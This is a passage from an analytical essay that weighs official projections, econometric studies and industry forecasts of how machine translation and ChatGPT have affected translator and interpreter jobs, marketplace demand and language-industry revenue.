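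A 74% rise in one year followed by a 19% fall in the next looks more like sampling error than a change in how translators work. Laid-off employees turning freelance can't account for much of the rise, because payroll jobs fell by only a tenth as much as self-employment rose. Still, the estimate stayed above 20,000 in 2024 and 2025, so part of the increase may be real. The earlier estimates may also have been too low. The NAJIT Observer wrote in 2021 that a self-employed share of 21% "sounds low". If so, some of the growth BLS has recorded since 2014 comes from counting freelancers it had missed for years.

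How well the 2014–24 projection did depends on the estimated share of translators and interpreters who were self-employed in 2024. If that share had still been 21%, as in 2022, the 55,000 payroll jobs would have meant a total of 69,600 jobs instead of 75,300. BLS's projection would then have been 8,900 too high, while the benchmark would have been 4,600 too low if based on projected total employment and 700 too low if based on actual employment. BLS's projection beats the first version of the benchmark only if the self-employed share was above about 23%, and the second only if it was above about 25%. BLS's published estimates of the share since 2022 have been 21%, 32%, 27% and 28%.

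Payroll jobs grew more slowly than the occupation as a whole. If the self-employed share in 2014 was between the 23% of 2010 and the 22% of 2016, there were about 47,000 payroll jobs that year. By 2024 that number had grown about 16%, a little faster than employment across the economy but far below the 29% that BLS projected for the whole occupation. On the same assumption, the number of self-employed grew by almost half.

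Data USA publishes another estimate of the workforce, which rose only slightly, from 81,854 in 2018 to 82,682 in 2024. The margin of error for 2024 is plus or minus 7,058 people, more than twice the 3,200 jobs by which BLS's projection missed the official count. Household samples include so few translators that no one can say with much confidence whether their total number has grown in recent years.

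Even a perfect count would not show how much work freelancers had lost, because BLS's household figures count people.

### What BLS said about computers

The fall in projected growth from 42% to 2% does not appear to have come with a new account of what the software could do. In the 2010–20 edition, the Bureau of Labor Statistics wrote that computers had made translators' work easier but that the jobs could not "be entirely automated", because computers "cannot yet produce work comparable to the work that human translators do."

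By the 2022–32 edition, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had changed "easier" to "more efficient" and qualified the claim with "many of these jobs" and "in most cases". Slator reported that in April 2025 BLS named artificial intelligence as one of the tools but kept the rest of the wording. In 2026, BLS was still using essentially the same sentence as fourteen years earlier.

The BLS statement was a fair description of machine translation in 2012, but it is out of date for ordinary text in the major languages. By 2025, the best systems ranked above professional translations in most of WMT's language pairs. BLS may be referring to interpreting, or to documents that a named person must answer for, but its statement is about the quality of translators' work.

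The reasons BLS gives for expecting demand have hardly changed either. In both the 2010–20 and 2024–34 editions, it cited a diverse population, international ties, military needs and video services that connect deaf callers with sign language interpreters. None of these explains why projected growth fell from 20% to 4% between two consecutive editions. Slator noticed the drop in 2023 and found no explanation in the profile. The 4% projection came out in the first year after ChatGPT's release, so AI is an obvious possible explanation. But the job count had also just fallen from 81,400 to below 70,000, which might have led BLS to lower the projection even without AI.

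BLS no longer expects translators' share of employment to rise. In the 2010–20 edition, it expected the share to rise by 24%. In the 2022–32 edition, it expected the share to stay almost the same, with job growth of 4% for translators and 3% for all occupations. For 2024–34, it projects a slight fall in share, with job growth of 1.7% for translators and 3.1% for all occupations.

BLS's projection is therefore nearly the same as the benchmark it tries to beat. A constant share would give 77,600 jobs in 2034, and BLS projects 76,600. The difference of 1,000 is much smaller than the error in the count of freelancers, so the result in 2034 is unlikely to show which forecast was better. It will only show whether both were wrong, as they would be if translators' jobs disappeared in large numbers. The profile gives a single number with no range or probability, so a young person choosing a career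 can't learn from it how likely BLS thinks such a loss is.

The older projections will be easier to judge. BLS projected 80,300 jobs for 2026, and the count in 2025 was 73,900, so the occupation would have to gain 6,400 jobs in one year to reach the projection. The jump in 2023 shows that the official count can rise that much without any hiring by employers. If the occupation had grown by the 7% that BLS expected for all occupations, it would have about 73,000 jobs in 2026. The projection of 100,900 jobs for 2030 looks far too high, since the latest edition implies fewer than 75,000 that year.

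### The share of US employment

Because the economy keeps adding jobs, an occupation's share of employment can fall while its number of jobs stays level. The Financial Times calculated in *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026) that interpreters and translators' share of US employment had fallen almost 20% below its peak. This is compatible with the rise in their share between 2014 and 2024 in BLS's totals, because the Financial Times counted only employees, which leaves out the jump in self-employment, and measured from the peak instead of from 2014.

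The size of the fall in the occupation's share of total employment is plausible. Payroll jobs in the table above fell by 13%, from 61,100 in 2019 to 53,200 in 2025. If total employment grew by 6% over the same period, the occupation's share would have fallen by 18% (0.87 ÷ 1.06 = 0.82).

The Financial Times also dates the end of rapid growth to around 2010, when Google Translate was taking off, and describes growth as slowing "to a crawl". BLS's figures show a milder slowdown. BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004* gives 25,410 payroll jobs. The number then grew by roughly 10% a year until 2010 and by about 3.5% a year from 2010 to 2019, which was still faster than growth in most occupations.

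About 70% of the drop in payroll jobs between 2019 and 2025 had happened by 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release, so it is hard to blame ChatGPT for most of the decline. Neural machine translation was already in wide use by then, but there were also travel bans and video hearings. The NAJIT Observer reported that many interpreters and translators had lost hours or clients in the pandemic, and that conference interpreters had suffered most.

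Schools and colleges account for nearly all of the fall in payroll jobs for translators and interpreters between 2021 and 2025. BLS's percentages imply that they went from about 13,200 of these jobs to 11,100, most of them probably in interpreting. MT should have affected translation firms first, but the sector that includes them, professional, scientific and technical services, had about 22,200 of these jobs in both years.

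Translation firms may still have employed fewer translators, because many also sell interpreting and could have hired interpreters instead. Schools may also have replaced some staff with agency workers. If a school district ends an interpreter's job and an interpreting company hires the same person, BLS records one fewer job in education and one more in professional services, a change that software did not cause.

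## Studies that isolate machine translation's effect on jobs

The official count of interpreters and translators in the United States rose from 58,400 in 2010 to 75,300 in 2024, while free MT spread to almost every phone. This rise doesn't measure MT's effect on the occupation, which depends on how many jobs there would have been in 2024 without MT, a number economists call the counterfactual. If the counterfactual was 75,000, MT made almost no difference. If it was 100,000, MT prevented about a quarter of those jobs from existing. It could also have been 65,000, in which case MT added jobs, perhaps because cheap translation brought in new customers who then paid for human work.

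A 2010 prediction that MT would cost translators jobs might therefore have been correct even though the number of translators rose. Trends in job postings have the same limitation as evidence. Lightcast's *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023) reported that translation apps hadn't cut the number of postings for language professionals, but postings might have grown much faster without the apps.

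Nobody can observe what would have happened to translators' jobs without machine translation, so researchers estimate it from what happened in places, languages or occupations that machine translation affected less.

### Google Translate in 695 local labor markets

In a 2025 study, Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labor markets in the United States in the years after Google released its Translate app in 2010. They estimated MT use in each area from how often people there searched for Google Translate. They took employment figures from the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau household survey.

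Where use of Google Translate grew more, the number of translators and interpreters grew less. Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), a set of lecture notes on the study, puts the effect at 0.7 percentage points less job growth for each 1% increase in use. Suppose the number of translators in a city grows by 20%, from 100 to 120. In an otherwise identical city where use rises by 10% more, the estimate implies growth of 13%, from 100 to 113.

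Frey, writing for the German foundation Convoco, puts the national total at about 28,000 fewer jobs between 2010 and 2023 than one might have expected without widespread adoption of machine translation. Most of these jobs were never created, since the official count rose over the period. The summary of the researchers' 2025 VoxEU column, *Lost in translation*, refers to "a decline in translator employment", which readers could easily mistake for a fall in the number of translators.

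A link between Google Translate use and slower job growth doesn't prove that one caused the other. If a county hospital cuts its interpreting budget, interpreters may lose their jobs and nurses may start using the app with patients who speak little English. The budget cut would have caused both. Immigration could hide any damage from MT, because new arrivals search for Google Translate and also need interpreters, so use and jobs rise together.

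To deal with such problems, Llanos-Paredes and Frey used an instrumental variable, which is something that raises the use of Google Translate in some places but has no other connection with translators' jobs. In a hypothetical example, a phone company preinstalls the app on the handsets it sells in half the country, for reasons unrelated to language. If use then rises by 2% more in that half and translator jobs grow by 1.4 percentage points less, each extra 1% of use reduces job growth by 0.7 points (1.4 ÷ 2). Hospital budget cuts would no longer distort the result, because they'd be about as likely in either half.

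Researchers can check whether an instrument changes how much people use machine translation, but they can't fully test whether it affects jobs in some other way. For example, if the phone company had chosen the cities with the best internet connections, businesses there might also have found it easier to hire translators abroad. Researchers would then have wrongly attributed the loss of jobs that had moved to Brazil to Google Translate.

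The study also includes placebo regressions, which repeat the analysis where MT should have had no effect. For example, a researcher might test whether the growth of Google Translate after 2010 is correlated with the number of translators before the app existed, or with the number of plumbers. An apparent effect on plumbers would mean that the areas differed in some way the study had missed. Llanos-Paredes and Frey report that both the instrument and the placebo tests support the negative relationship. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on whether the instrument could have affected translators other than through MT.

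The effect on wages seems to have been temporary. According to Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025), a short news item on the study, translators' wages dipped after Google Translate appeared and recovered as professionals moved to complex work that the software couldn't do. Wages may also have recovered because the lowest-paid translators left, which would raise the average even if no one's pay rose.

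MT also seems to have affected bilingual workers in other occupations. A company that exports to Germany, for example, might stop advertising for salespeople who speak German once its staff can translate their own emails. Using millions of job adverts, Frey found that areas with high use of MT had significantly fewer postings asking for Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese, though the declines were milder in IT and engineering. This finding makes the result for translators more believable because it comes from a separate source of data that covers far more jobs. But both results depend on the same measure of MT use, so a flaw in that measure could affect both.

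### Is search interest a good measure of use?

Gabriel Fairman, who founded the translation software company wxrks, thinks the measure is based on a misunderstanding of who buys translation. According to Gomes's *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators?*, he argues that ordinary people look up Google Translate to read a web page, while large companies buy translation through vendors and long-term contracts. Fairman's company sells software to the industry and has an interest in the answer, but his objection is reasonable. A business can run thousands of documents through MT without anyone searching for "Google Translate". People who have installed the app don't need to search for it either.

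If searches are an imprecise measure of use, the true effect is probably larger than the estimate, because random measurement errors tend to make a relationship look weaker. Searches could also be a useful stand-in for business use if both rose in the same places. A more serious problem is that searches may reflect something else that affects translators, such as a change in the local immigrant population. A good instrumental variable would help with this, but researchers still couldn't tell whether translators lost work to consumers using a free app or to companies using paid software.

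Fairman also objects that agencies have their own pools of freelancers and rarely advertise for translators. This doesn't undermine the main result, because Frey describes linking Google Translate to employment data, and the adverts were evidence about language skills in other jobs. Fairman also argues that translation jobs missing from the United States may now exist in countries such as Brazil or Vietnam. That could well be true of some of the 28,000 jobs, but it would explain the pattern across the 695 areas only if work had moved abroad faster from the areas where Google Translate was growing faster.

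Comparing local areas would also understate job losses, because translators often work for clients far away. If a manufacturer in Cleveland starts using MT and stops hiring a freelancer in Miami, MT use rises in Cleveland but the job disappears in Miami. Interpreters who work face to face are much more likely to live near their clients, so the method should detect lost interpreting jobs better than lost document work. This casts a little doubt on the finding, since the MT of the early 2010s was a poor substitute for an interpreter.

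The local numbers are also small. In 2010, the average area had 84 translators and interpreters (58,400 jobs spread over 695 areas). The American Community Survey covers only 1% or 2% of Americans each year, so it would have reached one or two of them in a typical area. Errors from samples this small make the estimate less precise, but don't necessarily push it up or down.

Finally, the national total rests on a stronger assumption than the local comparison. The study compares areas where use of Google Translate grew quickly with areas where it grew slowly, but no American city went without it. Estimating how many jobs there would be in a country without MT means assuming that the relationship between use and jobs holds far outside the range of the data.

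### Are 28,000 missing jobs plausible?

The roughly 28,000 missing jobs equal more than a third of the occupation in 2024. BLS counted 78,300 jobs in 2023, so without MT there would have been about 106,300, or 82% more than in 2010. The occupation would have had to grow by 4.7% a year for 13 years to reach that number. It actually grew by 2.3% a year, and even the highest BLS projection, for 2012–22, implied only 3.9%.

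Growth of 4.7% a year would have been possible. Payroll jobs for interpreters and translators had been growing by roughly 10% a year before 2010, so 4.7% would still have been a large slowdown. But it would have required stronger demand for translators than BLS expected at any point in the 2010s.

The 2012–22 BLS projection was 24,200 jobs too high. That is close to 28,000, but neither number confirms the other. BLS economists are supposed to allow for new technology, so their projection wasn't meant to describe a world without MT. The shortfall also includes the effects of the pandemic and any other mistakes BLS made about demand.

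The shortfall also depends heavily on the choice of year. Extending the projection by one year at the same rate gives about 96,500 jobs in 2023 and a shortfall of 18,200 instead of 24,200. The shortfall is smaller only because the estimated number of self-employed translators jumped that year.

The projection for 2020 is harder to reconcile with the study, because it was only 1,600 jobs too high. If the 28,000 losses had built up evenly, about 21,500 would have come by 2020. Without MT there would then have been about 102,900 jobs that year, compared with the 83,000 that BLS projected. BLS may have subtracted some jobs for MT, but probably not many, because it wrote at the time that computers couldn't do comparable work. So BLS may have greatly underestimated growth in demand, most of the losses may have come after 2020, or the estimate of 28,000 may be too high.

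MT probably slowed the growth of the occupation before ChatGPT existed, but the size of the effect is less certain. The figure of 28,000 is a rough estimate, and one half as large would fit the official numbers better.

### Google's neural upgrade on a freelance platform

Online freelance marketplaces keep a record of every job clients post, so researchers can measure work instead of workers.

Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal, in *AI-Driven Human Task Substitution*, studied one large marketplace around Google's switch to neural MT, using data from 2016 and 2017, and around the release of ChatGPT, using data from 2022 and 2023. Google upgraded its languages in stages, which created a natural experiment in which researchers could compare languages that had the new system with languages that didn't have it yet.

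This research used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the number of jobs in languages for which Google had upgraded its machine translation with the change in other languages. For example, if jobs fell by 12% in the upgraded languages and rose by 3% in the others, the upgrade's estimated effect would be a reduction of 15 percentage points. This assumes that all the languages would otherwise have followed the same trend. That may not hold exactly, because Google upgraded heavily used languages such as French and German first, and demand for these may have been changing for other reasons.

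*Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?*, an early version of the study, reported a considerable drop in the number of transactions for languages that the neural system covered. In the published version, Yilmaz and colleagues call the fall in demand for regular translations economically meaningful. The upgrade had no detectable effect on transcreation, which means adapting text such as an advertising slogan for another culture.

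*AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, a working paper from the same project, found fewer transactions both for individual translators and in the market as a whole. The market-wide drop helps rule out the possibility that the upgrade only encouraged more people to offer translations. That might have left each translator with fewer jobs, but it wouldn't have reduced the total.

The drop in transactions may still overstate the loss of work, because these studies count a one-paragraph email the same as a 200-page manual. Clients with short, simple texts were probably the most willing to try Google Translate, so the number of words translated by people may have fallen by less than the number of transactions.

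### Translators and web developers after ChatGPT

Anyone could use ChatGPT in many languages from its release, so it is harder to find languages that it left unaffected. Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs*, compared translators with freelancers in construction design, an occupation they expected ChatGPT to affect very little. Their data came from a marketplace with clients and freelancers in more than 180 countries. It covered May to October 2022 and January to October 2023, leaving out the two months around ChatGPT's release.

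The researchers started with 7,181 translators and 6,293 construction designers, removed inactive ones, and paired each translator with a designer who had similar experience, prices, ratings and numbers of jobs. They kept only very close matches, which left 2,276 people, about half of them translators. After ChatGPT's release, these translators accepted 9.0% fewer translation jobs and earned 29.7% less from translation than the comparison with designers implied.

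Compared with construction designers, web developers accepted 6.4% more jobs and earned 66.5% more. The contrast with translators makes some other explanations less likely. If construction design had happened to boom in 2023, for instance, both translators and web developers would have looked worse by comparison. The trends for translators and construction designers also did not differ significantly before ChatGPT's release.

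The falls of 9.0% in jobs and 29.7% in earnings seem to imply that translators' pay per job fell by almost a quarter, but much of the gap between the two figures may come from the statistical method. Before matching, 81% of the monthly records for translators contained no translation job. The researchers analyzed logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so they must have first added a number to each figure, presumably one.

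With that adjustment, a translator who goes from one job to none counts as going from two to one, a fall of 50%. But if the lost job paid $300, the translator's earnings count as falling from $301 to $1, a fall of more than 99%. The method therefore makes job losses look small, and the measured loss in earnings depends partly on whether the data are in dollars or cents.

A rough correction suggests that translators lost about 30% of their jobs, far more than 9%. They accepted an average of 0.43 jobs a month. The 9% drop applies to that number plus one, or 1.43, so it amounts to about 0.13 jobs, which is 30% of 0.43. The matched translators may have been busier than average, which would make the percentage lower. The same correction turns the web developers' 6.4% increase into about 22%.

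The losses grew over time, especially after March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Qiao and colleagues suggest that clients needed time to find out whether ChatGPT could replace a translator. They also found that experienced translators were more likely than inexperienced ones to leave the market. Web developers in the United States gained more than those elsewhere, but translators' losses did not depend on their location, which is some evidence that the damage wasn't limited to one country.

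### Why AI might help workers before it hurts them

Qiao and colleagues built a model to explain why translators and web developers fared so differently. In the model, AI helps freelancers by lowering the cost of doing a job, but hurts them by reducing the amount of work clients will pay a person to do.

In a simplified version, suppose a client will pay up to $100 for a job that costs the freelancer $40 worth of time, a difference of $60. A modest AI tool might cut the freelancer's cost to $25 and the client's limit to $95, raising the difference to $70. A much better tool might cut the cost to $15, but if the client can now get a decent result without a freelancer and will pay no more than $60, the difference falls to $45. The researchers call the point at which further improvement starts to hurt workers the inflection point.

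The model predicts that an occupation can go from gaining to losing as AI improves, but not from losing to gaining. To test this, the researchers added eleven more kinds of freelance work and compared the effects of ChatGPT's release with those of GPT-4. Some occupations gained both times, some lost both times, and some gained at first and then lost. None went from losing to gaining, which fits the model, but the test is weak because the two releases were less than four months apart.

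If the model is right, translation had probably passed its inflection point before ChatGPT, because Google's neural upgrade had reduced the number of jobs on a similar marketplace. The web developers' gains may not have lasted beyond the data, which end in October 2023. At that time ChatGPT could help with code but couldn't complete a whole project, and AI agents have since taken over much of the coding. The 2026 journal version (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*) reaches the same conclusions about the two occupations.

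### The Online Labour Index

The largest reported fall comes from the Online Labour Index, which the Oxford Internet Institute developed to track work on online marketplaces. According to the Financial Times, the number of new translation projects advertised on the major sites fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

Unlike the studies above, this is a simple before-and-after comparison. The drop it measures therefore includes any general decline in online freelancing after the pandemic, as well as jobs that clients moved to other sites or gave to the same translator again without advertising. It covers a longer period than the study by Qiao and colleagues, which followed translators for only ten months after the break. Losses of around 30% in the first year and almost 50% after two years would be consistent with each other, but the two figures measure different things.

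None of these marketplaces is typical of professional translation. The translators in Qiao's original sample earned an average of $112 a month from translation on the site, so few of them could have made a living from it. Freelancers in Europe get more than half of their work from language companies, which usually send it to people they already know. Marketplaces probably attract more clients with a single short text and a small budget, and these clients are the most likely to try a free chatbot first.

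### Before and after ChatGPT

Yilmaz and colleagues make the most direct comparison between neural MT and LLMs, because they studied both in the same marketplace. ChatGPT reduced the number of translation jobs substantially more than Google's upgrade to neural MT had. It also reduced transcreation, which the upgrade had not affected. A forecaster using only the data from 2016 and 2017 could reasonably have failed to predict this decline in creative work six years later.

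The other estimates are harder to compare. If the figure of 28,000 is correct, the United States had 26% fewer translators and interpreters in 2023 than it would have had without MT. The freelancers in Qiao's study may have lost a similar share of their jobs in less than a year, but a loss of jobs on a marketplace doesn't remove the same share of people from the occupation. Many translators who get less work from one source will look for work elsewhere, or accept a lower income for years before they leave.

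According to the Financial Times, Google Translate slowed the growth in translators' jobs, and more recent tools have had a greater effect. However, there is little sign of a sudden change in payroll jobs after ChatGPT's release, since most of the fall came before it. Employers may have responded to ChatGPT by sending less work to freelancers while keeping their own staff.

Better translations can't fully explain the fall in demand on the marketplaces. Qiao and colleagues cite early tests in which ChatGPT was competitive with Google Translate and DeepL, another online translator. A client who was satisfied with ChatGPT's translation in early 2023 could probably have got one about as good for free the year before. ChatGPT made it easier to ask for a different tone or a shorter version, and its fame may have led people who had never considered machine translation for paid work to try it. A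 forecaster who followed only translation quality would have had little reason to expect demand to fall so sharply at the end of 2022.

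## The forecast that cheaper translation would bring translators more work

Some people in the translation business expected machine translation to bring translators more work. They reasoned that it would lower prices, so companies would have far more text translated. Some of the additional text would still need a person, perhaps to check a machine's draft or rewrite an advertisement. If volume grew enough, translators would have more work overall even though machines translated most of the words.

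The argument for this forecast has some merit. A manufacturer that publishes its manuals in only five languages because translation is expensive might publish them in thirty if the price fell by 80%, and might pay someone to check the safety warnings in each. The 25 added languages would bring new work, but whether translators gained overall would depend on how much work they lost in the original five.

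### Volume, human share and time per word

The hours that people spend translating are the product of three quantities:

human hours = words translated × share handled by humans × hours per word

Translators' total working hours equal the number of words translated, times the share that humans handle (by translating them or post-editing a machine's version), times the hours each of those words takes. This formula is true by definition, so it can't prove the optimists right or wrong, but it shows what they have to assume. Suppose a company starts using machine translation and translates ten times as much text. If humans go from handling every word to handling a tenth of them, and each word takes them half as long, their total hours fall by half.

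| | Before MT | After MT |
|---|---|---|
| Words translated | 1 million | 10 million |
| Share handled by humans | 100% | 10% |
| Words handled by humans | 1 million | 1 million |
| Human time per 1,000 words | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| Human hours | 4,000 | 2,000 |

Translators handle a million words both before and after the tenfold rise in volume, but they now need half the time, so their work falls from 4,000 hours to 2,000. The company would have to translate 20 million words to give them 4,000 hours again.

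How much volume grows depends on how strongly buyers respond to a lower price. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is above one, the extra volume outweighs the lower price and buyers spend more in total. Higher spending may not protect translators, though, because the extra money doesn't have to go to them.

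Suppose the price of translation falls from 10 cents a word to 5 cents, and the price elasticity of demand is 1.5. A client who used to buy a million words will now buy about 2.8 million (2 to the power of 1.5), and the bill will rise from $100,000 to about $141,000. If translators' share of that money falls from 60% to 40%, because more of it pays for software and the language company's own staff, their income falls from $60,000 to about $57,000. At the same hourly pay, they work about 6% fewer hours, even though the client spends 41% more. With an elasticity of 2, the client would spend $200,000, and translators would earn more than before if they received more than 30% of it.

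*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a simulated labor market, unrelated to translation, where firms can take on AI workers as well as people. Unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points when the elasticity of demand was 1.5. It rose by less than one point when the elasticity was 4 or 8, because firms grew enough to use AI and keep their human workers. AI did about a third of the work in each case. At the lower elasticity, most of the lost jobs came from firms hiring less, which a count of layoffs would have missed.

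### Who forecast more work

In 2012, Jaap van der Meer's organization TAUS predicted that free machine translation would stimulate demand for premium translation, and that by 2020 "many more people will get paid" for translation services, according to its *Heh! It's Nearly 2020! Are You Ready?* (2019). In 2019, someone attending a TAUS event submitted the question "Who gets paid for translation in 2020?" TAUS replied that it had answered this seven years earlier and had been "pretty close", but didn't say how many people were being paid.

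Around the start of 2020, van der Meer promised in *Let the Roaring Twenties of Translation Begin!* that growing volumes would mean "plenty of work for everyone". In the same essay he wrote that translators knew their profession was "on the verge of disappearing, or at least changing dramatically", and that machines would no longer need translators' corrections in five, ten or twenty years, depending on the language and subject. Both statements can be true if translators move to other language work, but making both lets a forecaster claim success whatever happens.

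In December 2022, the company Translated estimated that demand for machine translation (MT) would grow at least 100-fold, and requests for professional translation about tenfold, once MT reached the company's target of one second of editing per word. It based the estimate on growing demand in a more global world and on MT becoming better and cheaper to use.

The forecast already allows for a large fall in the human share of translation. If MT grows 100-fold and professional translation tenfold, professionals' share of the total falls to roughly a tenth of what it was. Translators would still have much more work. With ten times as many requests of the same length, their total hours would fall only if the time per word fell by more than 90%.

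In April 2023, Lightcast, which collects job advertisements, issued a press release calling AI a partner for translators. Its economist Layla O'Kane said that translators were using AI "to get more done". Lightcast is sometimes grouped with the optimists because of this release, but the release reported steady job postings, not growth. It also suggested that people in the broader job market might likewise work alongside AI, but one occupation is too little evidence for that.

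### TAUS reviews its own predictions

In November 2024, TAUS marked its twentieth anniversary with an article by Van der Meer titled *Looking Back on 20 Years of TAUS. Where did we go wrong?* He regretted only one prediction, from 2018, that the 2030s would be the decade of the singularity, when machines would be at least as intelligent as humans. He wrote that today's models "simply reproduce what we humans feed them".

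That admission may have been premature. The 2030s hadn't begun, and within a year human raters had ranked machine translations above professional ones in most of WMT's language pairs. TAUS's forecast was about intelligence in general, but TAUS took the idea from Google's and Microsoft's claims about translation. For translation, the forecast now looks more accurate than its author thought.

The review doesn't mention the forecast that many more people would be paid, or a mistake that van der Meer had already admitted. Around 2020, he wrote that he and a co-author had been "overly optimistic" in 2017 about how quickly the industry would change. He explained that they had overlooked market forces and that "just because something is technically possible, it doesn't mean that it will happen."

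TAUS predicted "an expanding industry with many losers and winners" for 2030. The prediction includes a date but no quantity, and leaves open whether translators will be among the losers. In MultiLingual in April 2026, Jaap and Anne-Maj van der Meer described their outlook as "pragmatic optimism". They accepted that automation had made translation cheaper but said that lower cost "was never the real promise". It was the real promise for translators who hoped that low prices would bring them more work.

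### Stable vacancies and higher sales on eBay

The best evidence for the optimists on jobs came from the OECD. *Not lost in translation* (Borgonovi, Hervé and Seitz, 2023) used online job advertisements to track demand for translators and interpreters from 2015 to 2019 in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States, France, Germany, Italy and Sweden. Demand was roughly constant, and the OECD's *Bridging language barriers* (2023) concluded that advances in machine translation "did not replace the work of language professionals" in those years.

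In *How AI Affected Translation and Language Professionals*, Marques (2023) reports that postings rose over the period in France, Germany and Italy but not in Sweden. They grew notably in the United States and Canada between 2018 and 2019. In the United Kingdom, they fell considerably between 2016 and 2017 and then levelled off.

The main public translation services began switching to neural MT in 2016, so these figures are reasonable evidence that the switch didn't cause a sudden collapse in hiring. They are weaker evidence for the demand argument, which predicts growth. Job advertisements also exclude most freelance work.

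The biggest limitation is that the data end in 2019. The researchers sensibly stopped there to keep the pandemic from distorting the trends. But when Lightcast publicized the findings in April 2023, the newest data were more than three years old and ChatGPT had been available for five months.

The OECD itself was more cautious than Lightcast's headline. It reported concerns that the shift to post-editing would lower translators' pay, and cited early evidence that freelancers on a large online platform lost work and earnings after ChatGPT's release.

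The optimists' best evidence that translation increases demand for other things came from a study of eBay. In 2014, eBay introduced a new MT system that helped Spanish speakers in Latin America shop on the site. In *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2019) compared exports to those countries with exports to the rest of the world, before and after the change. Their working paper put the increase at 17.5%, and the later journal version put it at 10.9%.

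Even the lower figure is large for a small improvement in software. The new system was only about 7% more accurate than the one it replaced, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. One of the researchers said, according to MIT News, that making the world 26% smaller would have increased trade in these goods by the same amount.

The study supports the claim that better translation leads people to do more business across languages. It doesn't show that they then hire translators, because software did the translating on eBay. A seller who gained customers in Mexico may later have paid someone to translate a contract, but the study measured exports and would not have captured that work.

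Much of the world's untranslated text is unlikely to become paid work for translators, even as translation gets cheaper. TAUS's anniversary review cites CSA Research for the point that the industry translates only a tiny fraction of what exists, but much of the rest has stayed untranslated because it isn't worth the price of professional translation to anyone. TAUS's *The Localization Industry is Dead. Long Live Localization!* (2025) puts that price at about 10 cents a word on average, so translating a 200-word listing for a used camera lens would cost $20 in each language, which few sellers would have paid. When the price falls almost to zero, people will translate such text, but they will have little reason to pay a human to check it.

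Some of the new text will be worth having a translator check, such as safety warnings. For the optimists to be right, this checking had to replace the work translators were losing on text that clients used to pay them to translate.

### How many words people and machines translate

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the words that professionals translate. TAUS has published rough estimates at different times, including in *A To-Do List for the Translation Industry* (2016) and *A Journey into the Future of the Translation Industry*. The table converts them to words per day.

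| Year | Machines | Human translators or the translation industry |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 200 billion | 2 billion |
| 2019 | 820 billion (Google alone) | 0.5 billion |
| 2025 | 1 trillion | 1 billion |

These figures are very likely inconsistent, since together they imply that human output fell by about three quarters in three years and then doubled. The figure for Google is also hard to believe. TAUS wrote that Google translated 300 trillion words in 2019, but Google's own figure for 2026 is around a trillion a month, or 12 trillion a year. Google's traffic is unlikely to have fallen by 96%, so the two figures probably measure different things.

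In all the estimates, machines translate at least 100 times as many words as people do. The optimists were therefore right that cheap translation would lead to an enormous volume of it. The figures are too rough to show whether the amount people translate grew by 20% or shrank by 20%, but they show no sign of a tenfold increase.

### Revenue grew, then nearly stopped growing

Revenue is easier to estimate than the number of words translated. Nimdzi, a language-industry research firm, put the industry's worldwide revenue at $67.9 billion in 2023, up 5%. In 2024, it forecast growth of 7% a year, to $95.3 billion by 2028. A year later, according to MultiLingual's *Charting the Nimdzi 100* (2025), it had lowered its forecast to 5% a year, to $92.3 billion in 2029.

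The next table compares these forecasts with later estimates, in billions of dollars. All the forecasts except the one made in 2024 for that same year come from applying Nimdzi's annual growth rates.

| Year | Forecast made in 2024 | Forecast made in 2025 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 72.7 | – | 71.7 |
| 2025 | 77.8 | 75.3 | 72.6 |
| 2026 | 83.2 | 79.1 | 73.4 (projected) |

Revenue grew by only 1.3% in 2025, about a quarter of what Nimdzi had forecast that same year. After inflation, the industry probably shrank. Nimdzi now projects growth of less than 1% a year after 2026. Other firms are more hopeful. LocReport's *2026 Annual Global Market Report* (2026) cites a forecast by Fortune Business Insights of 7.6% growth a year, to $147.5 billion by 2034. That forecast starts from $81.5 billion in 2026, which differs from Nimdzi's estimate of the market's size by $8 billion.

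People may be buying more translation even though revenue has grown slowly. If the price per word fell by 20% and revenue stayed the same, clients would have bought 25% more words. But revenue covers everything the industry sells, so it limits how much human work clients can be buying at a given rate of pay.

### Growth that doesn't reach translators

Large companies have done better than the industry as a whole. LocReport's *The 2026 Slator Index* (2026) reports that the combined revenue of the companies in Slator's ranking rose by 8.2%, to $10.3 billion. The largest companies captured more than half of the market's growth, and mergers and acquisitions drove much of that growth. An acquisition raises the buyer's revenue even if clients order no more translation than before.

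The industry also sells much besides translation. Of the five largest companies in Nimdzi's 2025 ranking, LanguageLine mainly provides interpreters, and Sorenson provides sign language interpreting and captions for phone calls. These two companies had combined revenue of almost $2 billion in 2024, about 39% of the total for the five. TAUS assumes that translation accounts for half of the industry's revenue.

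TransPerfect, the biggest of the five, shows how company growth can mislead. Slator's *TransPerfect Posts 7% Growth in 2025* gives its revenue as $1.32 billion, but traditional language services made up less than half of this for the first time. The rest came from businesses such as contact centers, legal services and secure online storage for confidential documents. TransPerfect also reported strong demand for its translation-related services. But revenue from language services must have been at least $615 million in 2024 and less than $660 million in 2025, so it could have risen by a few percent or fallen.

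Some language companies are starting to supply data to AI developers. Slator's *Data-for-Ai as a Growth Opportunity for Language Solutions Integrators* puts that market's growth at 18% a year, and just over half of the readers Slator polled said their companies were active in it. Translators can earn money by writing or rating examples for these datasets, but this isn't the extra translation work that optimists predicted, and some of it will make AI better at replacing translators.

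Employment figures don't suggest that translators shared in the industry's growth. Worldwide revenue rose by 7% between 2023 and 2025, while the number of payroll jobs for American translators and interpreters hardly changed. The comparison is imperfect because the revenue is global and the jobs are only American. Online marketplaces also lost a large share of their translation projects after ChatGPT's release.

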